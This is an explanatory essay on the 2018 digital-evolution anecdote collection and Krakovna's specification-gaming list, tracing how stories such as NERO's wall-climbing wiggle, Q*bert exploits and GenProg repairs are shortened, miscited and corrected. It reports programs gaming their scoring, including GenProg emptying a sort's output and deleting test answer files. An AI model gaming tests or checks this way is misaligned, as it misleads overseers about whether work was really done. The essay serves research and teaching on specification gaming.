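# Collections of AI and Evolution Anecdotes: How Unverified Stories Are Gathered, Shortened, Cited and Corrected

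## The two collections and the path a story takes through them

Collections of AI and evolution anecdotes gather short accounts of computer programs that scored well on a task in a way their makers did not want or expect. Many of the stories people now tell about such programs come from two collections, both from the spring of 2018. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues ("the 2018 collection"), contains the recollections of researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. The other ("the master list") is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, started in April 2018 and that takes new entries through a submission form. Most of the stories in both are probably true in substance, but they are unevenly documented and tend to change as people retell them.

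One story in both collections is about NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), a video game from the University of Texas at Austin in which the player trains a team of simulated robots. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, players put up walls so that the robots would learn to get around obstacles. During development, the robots instead "consistently evolved a special kind of 'wiggle'" that took them straight up the vertical walls. They could do this because of a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial software that ran the game's physics. The team closed the loophole, and the robots then walked around the walls.

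The master list, preserved in a 2024 copy titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has a much shorter version. It records only that the robots in an unnamed video game "evolved a 'wiggle' to go over walls, instead of going around them". It omits the bug, the repair, and the fact that all this happened before the game's release in 2005, so a reader who sees only this row may well think that robots climbed walls in the finished game. The row also has an "Original source" column, absent from the longer version, which lists a 2005 research paper about NERO. A hand-off is the passing of a story from one person or document to the next. This one dropped several facts and added a claim about where the story came from.

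### Evolution, fitness and gaming

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that improves candidate solutions by copying them, varying the copies at random and keeping those that do best. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) describes how NERO evolves the behaviour of fifty robots on a shared training field without a programmer writing it. Each robot is steered by its own small neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections determine how the robot reacts to what it senses. Every 20 ticks of the game clock, the program replaces a poorly scoring network with a mutated offspring of two high scorers. A network can be replaced only after it has been in use for at least 500 ticks.

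The automatic score that decides which networks get copied is the fitness function. In NERO the player sets it with sliders that reward or punish such things as approaching an enemy, hitting a target or getting hit. The program measures each of these for every robot and expresses the result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average (z). It then multiplies each z by the matching slider setting (w) and adds up the products:

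fitness = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

This formula makes the wiggle easy to understand. Suppose a player rewards robots for approaching an enemy behind a wall. A robot that climbs over the wall approaches the enemy just as well as one that walks around it, and none of the components Stanley and colleagues list concerns the route. If the physics software happens to let a wiggling robot climb, wigglers will score well and leave offspring.

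Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the standard definition of the wider phenomenon: behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down. They also count the exploitation of simulator bugs, because the designer has in effect specified the task on a false assumption about the physics, so the wiggle qualifies. But they place the flipped block on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions as a brilliant, unforeseen move by a Go program, and admit that they know of no objective way to separate the unwelcome solutions from the welcome ones.

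### Who made the lists, and why

People swapped such stories long before anyone published a collection of them. In June 2005, Stanley (2005) announced the game NERO on the forum Slashdot in *AI Researchers Produce New Kind of PC Game*. One commenter asked whether the robots could learn "ethical cheats", meaning exploits of the game engine that the developers had not intended. Another replied that evolutionary algorithms excel at this, to the despair of the researchers who use them. A third recalled a graduate project on a robot with wheels and legs, in which the algorithm kept finding physically unrealistic solutions because of how the model computed contact between foot and ground.

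Stuart Armstrong, Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan later began to write the stories down, each in a list or post that predates the master list. The credit column in the 2024 copy of the master list names Branwen for ten of the 62 entries and each of the others for two. Armstrong's link leads to a page of examples of AIs "behaving badly", and Irpan's leads to a blog post of 14 February 2018. Branwen evidently kept collecting, since several of the entries that credit him describe work from 2019.

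The 2018 collection went online as a preprint in March 2018 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Its organizers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, worked in digital evolution and worried that the field's stories were being lost. Researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and leave the episode out of the paper, so the story is passed on only by word of mouth, which Lehman and colleagues call "prone to error and outright loss". They wanted to create a lasting record for their field and to persuade biologists that digital evolution can be as inventive as biological evolution. So the 32 anecdotes they chose from replies to a call on mailing lists include many in which nothing went wrong, such as evolved dance tracks that did well in clubs, or digital parasites that appeared the first time a simulated ecosystem ran without crashing.

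Krakovna had a different purpose, which was to provide a resource for AI safety research and discussion. In April 2018 she merged the examples of specification gaming scattered across existing lists into one list, which started with 30 entries. She found it useful in conversation because people who hear a single example tend to reply that one can just close the loophole, and they find that harder to say after hearing fifty. Her subject was narrower than Lehman's, and she borrowed from only part of his collection. Twelve entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* credit Lehman's 2018 collection and two more name it as their original source, and all fourteen come from its chapters on badly chosen fitness functions and on bugs.

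In April 2020, Krakovna and eight colleagues at DeepMind published an article on the company's website that drew on the list, which by then had around 60 examples. The article used the examples to explain what causes specification gaming and to argue for research on preventing it. A story that began as a programmer's memory could now reach the public under DeepMind's name.

### The six hand-offs

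A story that travels the whole way passes through six hand-offs. A careful user has a different question to ask at each.

| Hand-off | What happens | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Someone tells what happened in an experiment, perhaps years later | Did the teller run or see the experiment, and did anyone make a record at the time? |
| Collection | Editors gather, select and reword the accounts | What did the editors check, and against what? |
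| One-line summary | Someone cuts the account to a sentence | Which caveats dropped out? |
| Citation | A writer attaches a source to the story | Does that source contain the story? |
| Public retelling | A journalist, blogger or speaker tells it to outsiders | Which version did the reteller use, and what did he or she add? |
| Correction | Someone finds a mistake and fixes it | Which of the copies in circulation got the fix? |

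The story of NERO's wiggle starts from a fairly good source. Kenneth Stanley, who proposed the game, and Risto Miikkulainen, who wrote the 2005 paper with him, both co-wrote the 2018 collection. The story is therefore very likely a first-hand account, though Lehman and colleagues do not name the teller, and it was told more than a decade after the event.

The wording then changed between versions of the collection. In the preprint, which Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018) quotes, the loophole is "apparently a little-known bug" in Torque. In the journal version, it "resulted from" a little-known bug. The word "apparently" showed that the teller was not sure of the cause. Somebody may have confirmed the bug in the two years between the versions, but the journal text cites no bug report or other evidence, so a reader cannot tell whether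 the cause was confirmed or the sentence was only edited.

The 2005 paper listed as the "original source" in the master list documents the game but does not support the anecdote. In it, Stanley and colleagues describe robots that learned to follow a wall until they came to an opening, and that later ran through whole mazes, but they mention no wiggling or climbing. Neither do two other accounts of the game from the same year. *Real-time Learning in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Cornelius and colleagues, 2005) reports only that the robots learn to find their way through mazes, and the University of Texas at Austin's *Project NERO* page shows a team filing around the end of a long wall. None of this contradicts the story, since the robots did walk around walls once the team had fixed the bug. Lehman and colleagues put their reference after the sentence that introduces NERO, well before they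 mention the wiggle, and whoever filled in the row probably took a reference for the game as a reference for the whole paragraph.

Improbable Research, which publishes science humour, reprinted the preprint's paragraph word for word in a blog post on 20 April 2018, so the post still includes the caveat that the journal dropped. The 2024 copy of the master list, six years after the list began, still had not corrected its claim that the 2005 paper was the original source.

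### What "unverified" can mean

People call a story unverified when the trail breaks somewhere, but the word covers four situations that call for different responses.

It can mean that no record of the event survives, which may be true of the wiggle. An old build of the game, a bug report or an email between programmers could still turn up, but the three published accounts from 2005 include none of these. Without such a record, the remaining evidence is the memory of people who were there, and an outsider can do little except ask them.

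It can also mean that a record exists and nobody has looked at it. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Lehman and colleagues link to a video of this. A lecturer who tells the story without watching the video is passing on something unchecked, even though checking it would take a minute.

A third possibility is that the record differs from the story. In 2018 a team at the University of Freiburg ran an evolutionary algorithm on the Atari game Q*bert, and the resulting player learned to repeatedly lure an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the trick works because the kill brings enough points for an extra life. According to Lehman and colleagues, it works because the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. These explanations conflict, so at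 least one must be wrong about what happened in the game. There is no reason to doubt that the player jumped, but the explanation needs to be rewritten, and the Freiburg team's paper and video are the places to look for the correct one.

Finally, the event may never have happened. Someone may have misremembered, or people may have begun to repeat a joke or a hypothetical case as fact. Nothing suggests this about the wiggle, given who helped to write the 2018 collection. But an invented story looks much like a true one that left no records, and a broken citation does not show which one the reader has found.

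Users of the master list have not always kept these possibilities apart. In a later review of the list, one reader recalled having to make up examples of specification gaming on the spot when explaining AI risk, confident that they were representative but unsure whether they had ever occurred. The list was a relief because it provided cases the reader "knew had actually happened", with an original source to show anyone who wanted to follow up. That confidence is justified for many entries. But someone who followed up on the wiggle would find a paper on robots that walk around walls, and might reasonably conclude that somebody had made the story up.

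Krakovna had never claimed that every story on the list was true, although the reader had assumed so. She had promised a list that was comprehensive and up to date. By her own account, she spent about ten hours putting other people's examples into a common format, tightening some of the summaries and checking whether entries fitted the definition of specification gaming. That screening did not establish whether the behaviour had actually occurred. Another reviewer was more careful and praised the list "insofar as it's accurate". Of all the people who passed the wiggle story along, only Lehman and colleagues said they had checked anything, describing their collection as "fact-checked".

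## Gathering and checking researchers' recollections

Lehman and colleagues use the word "fact-checked" once, in the abstract of the 2018 collection. Whether that word is accurate depends on how they gathered the stories and what happened to the stories afterwards.

The three organizers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became an author, and the paper by Lehman and colleagues has 53 authors. According to the acknowledgements, the idea for the collection came from a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a Michigan State University laboratory more than a decade earlier. The idea of offering authorship to contributors came from Tim Taylor, who had tried it on a review of artificial life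 on the web.

### Why ask the people who were there

The case for collecting researchers' recollections is that experienced researchers know evolutionary algorithms often surprise their makers, but a newcomer who reads only the published papers is unlikely to learn this. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why papers rarely mention these surprises. Many scientists think surprise is too subjective to include in a paper. The surprising result is often irrelevant to the question under study or interferes with studying it. Journals also expect researchers to report the experiments that finally worked as if they had run no others, and reviewers often enforce this convention.

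The stories survive in conversation, and some disappear when researchers retire. Two of the anecdotes describe results that were nearly lost because the researchers thought them unimportant. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, inspected by hand simulated genomes that had kept a costly gene for cooperation, and thought he was seeing an uninteresting quirk of the program. At a lab meeting, his colleagues recognized it as gene overlap, which also occurs in nature. Carole Knibbe mentioned a link between genome size and mutation rate, which she thought trivial, to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor, and he told her it was a scoop.

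Only the experimenters could have supplied these stories. A log file can show that a robot walked on its elbows, but not that its makers had thought this impossible, and a collection about surprise needs to record what people expected. Lehman and colleagues therefore have a good case for asking witnesses, but a weaker one for relying on them alone. They argue that experimenters are well placed to report "on their subjective experience of surprise". This is fair, but the argument doesn't extend to which bug caused the behaviour or how many runs it appeared in.

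### What "fact-checked" covers

Lehman and colleagues describe the call for anecdotes, the selection, the offer of authorship and the sorting of the chosen stories into four themes, but they never describe the checking. Apart from the abstract, they come closest in the discussion, where they give as one motive the wish to "collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists". They do not say who checked the stories or against what. They also do not mention asking for code or logs, questioning a second person from the same laboratory, or dropping a submission because it failed a check. In the acknowledgements, they thank the people whose anecdotes were not included, but they do not thank anyone for verifying the stories. The paper does not include the text of the call, so a reader cannot tell what evidence it asked for.

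Some checking very probably took place. All 53 authors presumably had a chance to read the draft, and many could have objected to a wrong account of an experiment they had worked on. For instance, the paper on the elbow-walking robot has four authors, all of whom also co-wrote the collection. But these researchers would have been approving accounts of their own work, whereas fact-checking in journalism usually means that someone other than the writer compares the text with independent evidence. The safe reading of "fact-checked" here is that the researchers stood by the printed versions of their stories, and nothing in the paper supports a stronger reading.

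At least seven of the stories came from experiments that one of the three organizers in charge of the selection had worked on. Jeff Clune co-wrote the papers cited for five of them, and Dusan Misevic co-wrote the papers cited for two more. This isn't improper in a small field, but it makes describing the procedure more important.

### What the references support

Readers can do part of the checking themselves by looking at what each of the paper's 149 references supports. A reference may support the surprise or only the experiment in which it happened, so the stories may be less well documented than the number of references makes them look.

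The table below sorts the stories by this test. It counts a new story whenever a project has its own paragraph under a heading in the paper. This gives 34 stories, two more than Lehman and colleagues count, though they do not number theirs. A story goes in the last row if nobody who ran the experiment co-wrote the paper. Otherwise, its row depends on whether the paper gives a reference for the surprise, only for the project, or for neither. References to a general method do not count.

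| Evidence offered in the text | Number | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| A reference for the surprise itself | 10 | Program repair that cheated the tests; absurd rock layers; Q*bert; robot arm with a dead motor; step-counting organism; inchworm and horse gaits; parasites in Tierra; Drake's rule; code bloat; costly genes overlapping vital ones |
| A reference for the project only | 20 | Sims's falling creatures; his swimmers and jumpers; tall "jumpers" that somersaulted; networks that exploited alternating food and poison; organisms that "played dead"; 20-metre lens; vibrating soft robots; aircraft brake; NERO; forced-open gripper; elbow walking; signalling robots; compact multiplexer; spinning light-seekers; car evolved from a face; tables; museum exhibition; leftover fin; doubled genomes; setbacks on the way to a complex function |
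| No reference for the project | 3 | Carbon atoms; tic-tac-toe; dance tracks |
| No experimenter among the authors | 1 | Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit |

A few placements are debatable. For some of the 20 stories in the second row, the cited paper will turn out to report the surprise. The last story in that row is an obvious candidate, because the cited study itself found that organisms in the program Avida evolved a difficult logical function by way of harmful mutations. Five of the 20 stories come with a link to a video.

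The story of the forced-open gripper, in the same row, is less well supported than it looks, because its reference is for an earlier experiment in which a robot arm moved a box with a working gripper. In a follow-up, the team disabled the gripper, and the arm unexpectedly forced it open by hitting the box in just the right way.

The last two rows show the difference between a first-hand account and a documented one. Thompson did not help to write the collection, but he published a paper on his circuit in 1996, so readers can consult his own account. Peter Bentley was there when his group evolved dance music, but his story has no reference. By his account, a distribution contract with Universal Music required the group to keep the source of the music secret, which would explain why. Such a contract, and the records themselves, may still exist.

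### Carbon atoms on a single point

William Punch's story has no date, no reference and no named physicists. Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, was helping physicists look for a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty atoms. His evolutionary algorithm proposed arrangements, and the physicists' model of the forces between atoms scored them. The algorithm proposed putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics. Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists patched the model, but the next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

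A little physics helps in judging this. The most common formula for the energy of a pair of atoms in such searches is the Lennard-Jones potential. For atoms at a distance r, with constants A and B, it has the form

energy = A/r¹² − B/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. Halving the distance multiplies the attraction by 64 and the repulsion by 4,096, so the energy rises steeply as atoms get closer and has no finite value at r = 0. Under this formula, atoms piled on one point would get the worst possible score. If the story is right, the physicists' model must have lacked such a repulsion at very short range, or their program must have mishandled a distance of zero, for instance by skipping the pair. Either is plausible, because physicists fit their models to the distances at which atoms normally sit. But the anecdote does not include the formula or identify the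 second law that the results broke.

The nearest published work is a doctoral thesis that Punch supervised, Cherba's *Molecular Conformation of Clusters by Genetic Algorithm Using Spatial Operators* (2005). Cherba used an evolutionary algorithm to find the structure of the buckyball. He scored each candidate by comparing the distances between its atoms with a target list, because a search for low energy alone would have led to a different structure. By his figures, the buckyball has a Lennard-Jones energy of −44.1, while the lowest known arrangement of sixty atoms has −305.8. *Conformation of an ideal bucky ball molecule by genetic algorithm* (Cherba, Punch and colleagues, 2005) also uses distances between pairs of atoms. Both works confirm that Punch knew this kind of problem well, but neither can serve as the source of the anecdote, which is about an energy model and may come from a different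 project and different years.

The core of the story is therefore plausible and comes from a named person who was there. The dialogue is less reliable, because quotation marks suggest exact words, and a witness who supplies them years later is reconstructing them unless someone wrote them down at the time.

### A tic-tac-toe move that crashed the opponents

The second case comes from a graduate AI class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. For their final project, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most submitted conventional search programs. One entry used SANE, a method for evolving neural networks that Miikkulainen had developed with David Moriarty.

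The network in this entry gave its move as a pair of coordinates, which it computed using units with an exponential activation function. An input of 5 to such a unit gives about 148, and an input of 20 gives about 485 million, so the network could easily output a move extremely far away. Many opposing programs expanded their stored board to include every move. A program that stored the board as a full square grid 485 million squares wide would need more than 10¹⁷ cells. These opponents ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited, so networks that opened with a distant move won a lot of games.

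The story has two references, both for the method. One, *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies* (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1995), describes evolving networks to play Othello against a search program. It was published two years before the class, so it cannot record what happened there. Class projects rarely lead to publications, so there is little reason to expect one here.

The mechanism makes sense, but the anecdote omits what the student trained the networks against. Evolution can favour the distant move only if the networks play many games against programs that crash on it and the scoring counts a crash as a win. The student may have used classmates' programs before the contest, or something else. Miikkulainen, as the teacher, would have known the outcome, but the student, who is unnamed in the collection, would know more about the training. This story should be easier to confirm than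 Punch's because a whole class saw the contest, and several students presumably remember their programs crashing.

### Karl Sims's falling creatures

The falling creatures have the best support of the three, because Sims published an account of his project at the time. According to Lehman and colleagues, he scored simulated creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snakelike movement. Instead he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some somersaulting to get further. Sims prevented this by letting each creature's body settle before rewarding motion.

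In his 1994 paper, Sims warns that on land it can be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed by simply falling over. To prevent this, he first ran the simulation without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. He does not describe any particular creature that fell, but it is much more likely that he saw the behaviour than that he merely foresaw it, since people seldom add a stage to a simulation for a problem they have never had. Sims also co-wrote the collection, which links to a video.

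According to the collection, the early simulator for Sims's swimmers used Euler's method, which moves the simulation forward in simple steps and builds up errors when parts move fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts gained free energy from these errors. The 1994 paper describes a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts its step size, as one would expect if Sims had fixed the simulator before publishing, but this description does not document the twitching.

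Long before 2018, writers had begun to describe outcomes that Sims guarded against as things that had happened. In another experiment, he made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, and he started taller creatures further back so that they could not win by falling onto it. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote in 1999 that creatures "evolved to exceptionally tall statures" and took control of the cube. She may well be right, but there are now two stories about tall creatures that fall, one about speed and one about a cube, and anyone who relies on memory can easily merge them.

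Digital experiments have an advantage over most remembered events because someone else can run something similar. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's work on ordinary PCs, and their paper *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* discusses deficiencies in the off-the-shelf physics software they used. Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping in another simulator and got tall creatures that scored by somersaulting. These results make Sims's story more credible by showing that this kind of exploit is easy to get, but they cannot confirm what his own creatures did in the early 1990s.

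### What memory, selection and credit do to a story

Lehman and colleagues mention hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. They raise it to ask readers for some leeway towards experimenters who failed to foresee an exploit, but it also affects the experimenters' own memories. Once a programmer knows the cause of a strange result, it is hard to remember how long they were puzzled or which wrong explanations they considered first. Remembered stories are therefore likely to be tidier than the events, and to make the causes seem clearer than they were at the time.

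Eyewitnesses can also change details as they tell a story. In his essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen transcribes a 2011 interview with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Minsky recalls a friend's machine that learned to tell Bach's chorales from students' exercises. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the machine could tell them apart by the notes in one corner of the page. He first says this was the lower left corner, then a few sentences later says it was the lower right. This harmless slip is typical of the mistakes honest eyewitnesses make.

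Minsky then tells a second story, about a machine that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs but was only measuring how dark the pictures were. He does not name the institution or claim to have been there, and Branwen concludes that the event probably never happened. A listener would have had trouble hearing any difference between the two stories, so a collector has to ask each teller how they know.

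Misstating what the researchers intended does more damage. Branwen quotes a 2017 article about a neural network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The writer presents this as a training mistake, but the researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. He was recalling something he had read, not his own work, but the error is still serious for any collection of surprises because it presents a deliberate demonstration as an accident.

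Selection also adds bias. The organizers wanted stories that were scientifically important and "even entertaining", and an embellished story is often more entertaining than an accurate one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 90 submissions were embellished and that each of these was twice as likely to be chosen as an accurate one. About six of the 32 chosen stories would then be embellished, compared with between three and four if every submission were equally likely to be chosen. This could happen without any dishonesty by the editors, and outsiders cannot measure the effect because the rejected submissions remain unpublished.

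Making contributors authors gives them a reason to be accurate, because their names are attached to the stories and few researchers would want to publish an invention in front of colleagues who know better. It also gives them a reason to tell a story the organizers will pick, since a few good paragraphs can then earn them a journal publication. A more practical drawback is that the paper does not match its 53 authors to their stories, so a reader who wants to question a witness often has to guess which one to write to.

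### How students of animal behaviour dealt with anecdotes

Researchers on animal minds faced these problems more than a century earlier. In 1882 George Romanes, a younger colleague of Darwin's, published *Animal Intelligence*, a large collection of anecdotes from correspondents and from print. He has a reputation for credulity, but his preface stated rules for accepting anecdotes that were more explicit than any Lehman and colleagues set out. He accepted no alleged fact without a named source. If he did not know the observer, he considered how much opportunity there had been for faulty observation. He also tabulated important reports from unknown observers to see whether independent reports matched them.

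These rules tested whether an observation was reliable, but Romanes's mistakes were mainly in interpretation. He described a cat that opened a door by jumping up and pressing the latch, and concluded that cats understand something of how a door works. C. Lloyd Morgan answered this kind of reasoning in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). He had watched his fox terrier Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to put his head through the railings to look out, happened to lift the latch, and only gradually became quick at it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have credited him with understanding. Morgan's rule, now known as Morgan's canon, was not to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it.

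In 1898 Edward Thorndike, who tested animals in puzzle boxes, objected that anecdotes about animals were a biased sample. He pointed out that dogs get lost all the time and nobody writes to a journal about it, but a dog that finds its way home over a great distance becomes an anecdote.

Both objections apply to digital evolution. Punch could see where the atoms were, and the developers of NERO could see robots go up a wall, but why these things happened is a separate question, and the two conflicting explanations of the Q*bert trick show how easily the answer can be wrong. Thorndike's lost dogs correspond to the runs in which an algorithm did what its maker wanted or simply failed.

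In the 1980s, Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne revived the collecting of anecdotes under stricter conditions. They studied tactical deception, in which an animal benefits by using a normal act where another is likely to misread it. In one case they observed, an adult baboon had just dug up some food when a young baboon screamed as if under attack. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the food. Deception works only if it is rare, so no single observer sees much of it. Whiten and Byrne therefore asked other primatologists, rather than the public, for their records. They worked from a written definition and looked for patterns that recurred across reports. They published their analysis in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1988, and their 1990 catalogue contains 253 records.

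The journal printed replies from other researchers alongside the 1988 article. Irwin Bernstein objected bluntly that the plural of anecdote is not data. Cecilia Heyes argued a few years later that anecdotes could not settle whether an animal understands what another believes, since chance or ordinary learning could produce the same behaviour. More records of the same kind would not remove that difficulty. Both critics could, however, see how Whiten and Byrne had defined and classified their cases.

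Gathering and checking stories for the 2018 collection was simpler in one respect, because most of them do not depend on what a robot or program understood. The collection could still have included its own written definition, published catalogue and printed objections.

### What to ask a witness

A call for anecdotes could get most of the missing information with one page of questions, if the editors published the answers with the stories:

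- Did you run the experiment, watch it, or hear about it from someone else? Who else was there?
- When did it happen, and when did you first write it down?
- What did you expect beforehand, and did you record that anywhere?
- What did you see? Please describe this separately from your explanation of it.
- How did you find the cause, and how sure are you? Did the behaviour stop when you fixed it?
- How many runs did you do, and in how many did it happen?
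- What survives (code, settings, logs, video, emails), and may we deposit a copy?
- Does any publication describe the event itself, and on which page?
- Are any quoted words exact, or are you giving the gist?

The editors should ask a second participant, if there is one, the same questions before that person reads the first account. In Punch's case, the second participant would be one of the physicists.

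## Shortening a story to one line

A witness who answers all those questions will give a collector several pages, but most people who pass a story on want a sentence or two, which the master list provides. Lehman and colleagues describe Peter Krcah's jumping creatures in about 260 words, and the matching row in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of the list, has 32. Comparing rows with the longer accounts they summarize shows which details people cut and whether the cuts change the point of the story.

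### How the list works

The list is a spreadsheet with one example per row. Its eight columns hold a title, a description, a link to a video or image, the authors, the original source, a link to that source, a credit for whoever supplied the example, and a link for the credit. Descriptions range from 11 to 136 words, and 28 of the 62 rows link to a video or image. No column records how often the behaviour occurred, what stopped it, or the evidence that it happened. A contributor who wants to keep such details has to fit them into the description.

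The list grew quickly at first. It had 30 examples in April 2018, and contributors had sent in 20 more through the form by late 2019. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which announced the list on the Alignment Forum, mentions a number of new submissions after a burst of attention. The list then barely grew, from around 60 examples in April 2020 to 62 in the copy from April 2024, where the most recent work dates from 2021. Krakovna can change the live spreadsheet at any time, so anyone who cites the number of entries should also give the date of the copy.

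Krakovna has good reasons for the format. People enjoy reading about programs that cheat, and she saw many of them post their favourite examples on Twitter. One standard spreadsheet is easier to refer to than several lists in different styles, and contributors who can add their own examples keep it current and feel some ownership of it. She also used it in research, to distinguish cases where designers wrote the wrong reward from cases where the program exploited a faulty implementation of the reward. Her main argument for the list is that people who aren't persuaded by one loophole are persuaded by fifty, and this also depends on keeping the entries short. Fifty stories as long as Krcah's in the 2018 collection would come to 13,000 words, compared with 1,600 for fifty as long as his row in the spreadsheet.

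Krakovna also compiled the list quickly, spending ten hours on the first fifty examples, an average of 12 minutes each. That was enough time to list them because other people had already found and summarized most of them, but it would rarely have been enough to check whether an event had happened. Many of the summaries are older than the list, so a mistake in it may have come from an earlier summary.

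### Mushrooms and images

The row titled "Data order - mushrooms" is about neural networks evolved to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. According to the row, the networks took advantage of the alternating order of the data and "didn't actually learn any features of the input images".

The 2018 collection has the same story without any images. Simulated creatures met a series of objects and were rewarded or punished for each one they ate. The researchers reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation, so each creature had to learn this during its own life. To their surprise, some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by expecting the opposite of its last result. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order. The collection gives a mushroom as an example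 of a poisonous object and an apple as an example of an edible one. Lehman and colleagues also compare the networks to a blind person who could somehow identify poisonous mushrooms by colour, which is probably where the images came from.

The row's original source is Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*. Their networks had ten inputs: four for the summer food items, four for the winter ones, and two that signalled reward and punishment. A network ate an item if its single output was above zero. Ellefsen and colleagues explain that they were modelling a stage of thought after the brain has recognized an object. The networks therefore had no visual features to learn, because the inputs identified each item directly.

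The paper does not mention the flaw either. In the published experiment, each creature met the season's four items in a new random order every day, out of 24 possible orders. A creature that ate every second item would make the right choice half the time on average and score 0.5, the same as one that ate everything. If food and poison strictly alternated, the same habit could earn close to the maximum score of 1. The published experiment is evidently the repaired version, so someone who follows the row's link will find a paper that seems to contradict the row. Similarly, a reader who looks up the NERO wiggle finds robots that walk around walls.

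The shortened row keeps the point about order. The mention of images does more harm, because it makes the experiment seem to be about image classification. Image classifiers do pick up accidental patterns, and a lecturer could easily use the row to warn about this, but the experiment is not evidence of it. Ellefsen and colleagues were studying whether networks made of separate modules forget less when they learn something new.

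### Two ways to pass a test

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs by evolving their code. Its fitness function counts the tests a candidate passes. The master list has two rows about GenProg. In one, the tests checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list. In the other, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg deleted the file.

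Both rows cite a talk by Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Lehman and colleagues cite the talk for the sorting program but cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, for the deleted files. Weimer's slides contain both stories, whereas the 2010 paper describes the right project but does not mention the deleted files. It comes closest when Schulte and colleagues explain that they left out two programs because the tests could not contain badly behaved variants, and that they ran everything in a virtual machine because mutated code might do anything. Lehman and colleagues therefore cite a source that documents the surprise only for the sorting program and for another program that slept forever.

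Here the master list has a better citation than the collection it credits, but the title belongs to both the slides and Weimer's published text. The published text is an abstract and a list of references, and in it Weimer offers to discuss mistakes made with GenProg "time permitting". A reader who looks up the title in a library will probably find this text, which has neither story, so a citation should specify the slides.

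In the row about the files, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files", which also changes the story. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, many programs that were still clearly broken suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted all the target files when it ran, and because of how the researchers had written the test, every other program then got a perfect score too. Selection works on differences in score, so the program that deleted the files had no advantage once they all scored perfectly. The deletion was a single destructive accident, and GenProg had not learned to do it. The accident is a good reason to keep the answer file out of a program's reach, but it is poor evidence that selection favours sabotage.

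Neither row includes the lesson Weimer himself drew. He compared automated repair to a child who gets into the bath but doesn't wash, because nobody mentioned washing. In his first example, GenProg had five tests for a small web server and one security hole to fix, in the function that accepts data from visitors. It removed the function. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. Weimer notes after the sorting story, too, that more tests give a better repair, and he sums up the relationship in a formula:

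repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

In other words, a better algorithm cannot make up for poor tests.

This matters for the argument Krakovna uses the list to make. The web server example supports people who reply that one can just close the loophole, since one more test was enough there. But Weimer also lists programs that killed the process that had started them, slept forever to get around a limit on processor time, or emailed the developers so often that Amazon suspected them of sending spam. Someone had to discover each of these behaviors before anyone could prevent it. On balance the full talk supports Krakovna, but the two rows leave out that some of the repairs worked.

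### From "some" to "the creatures"

Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and the row about them ends with "The creatures developed a long vertical pole and flipped over instead of jumping." Lehman and colleagues describe two rounds of experiments. In the first, Krcah scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, and creatures about 15 cm tall jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally a creature scored well just by being a tall tower that never moved.

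To close this loophole, Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air.

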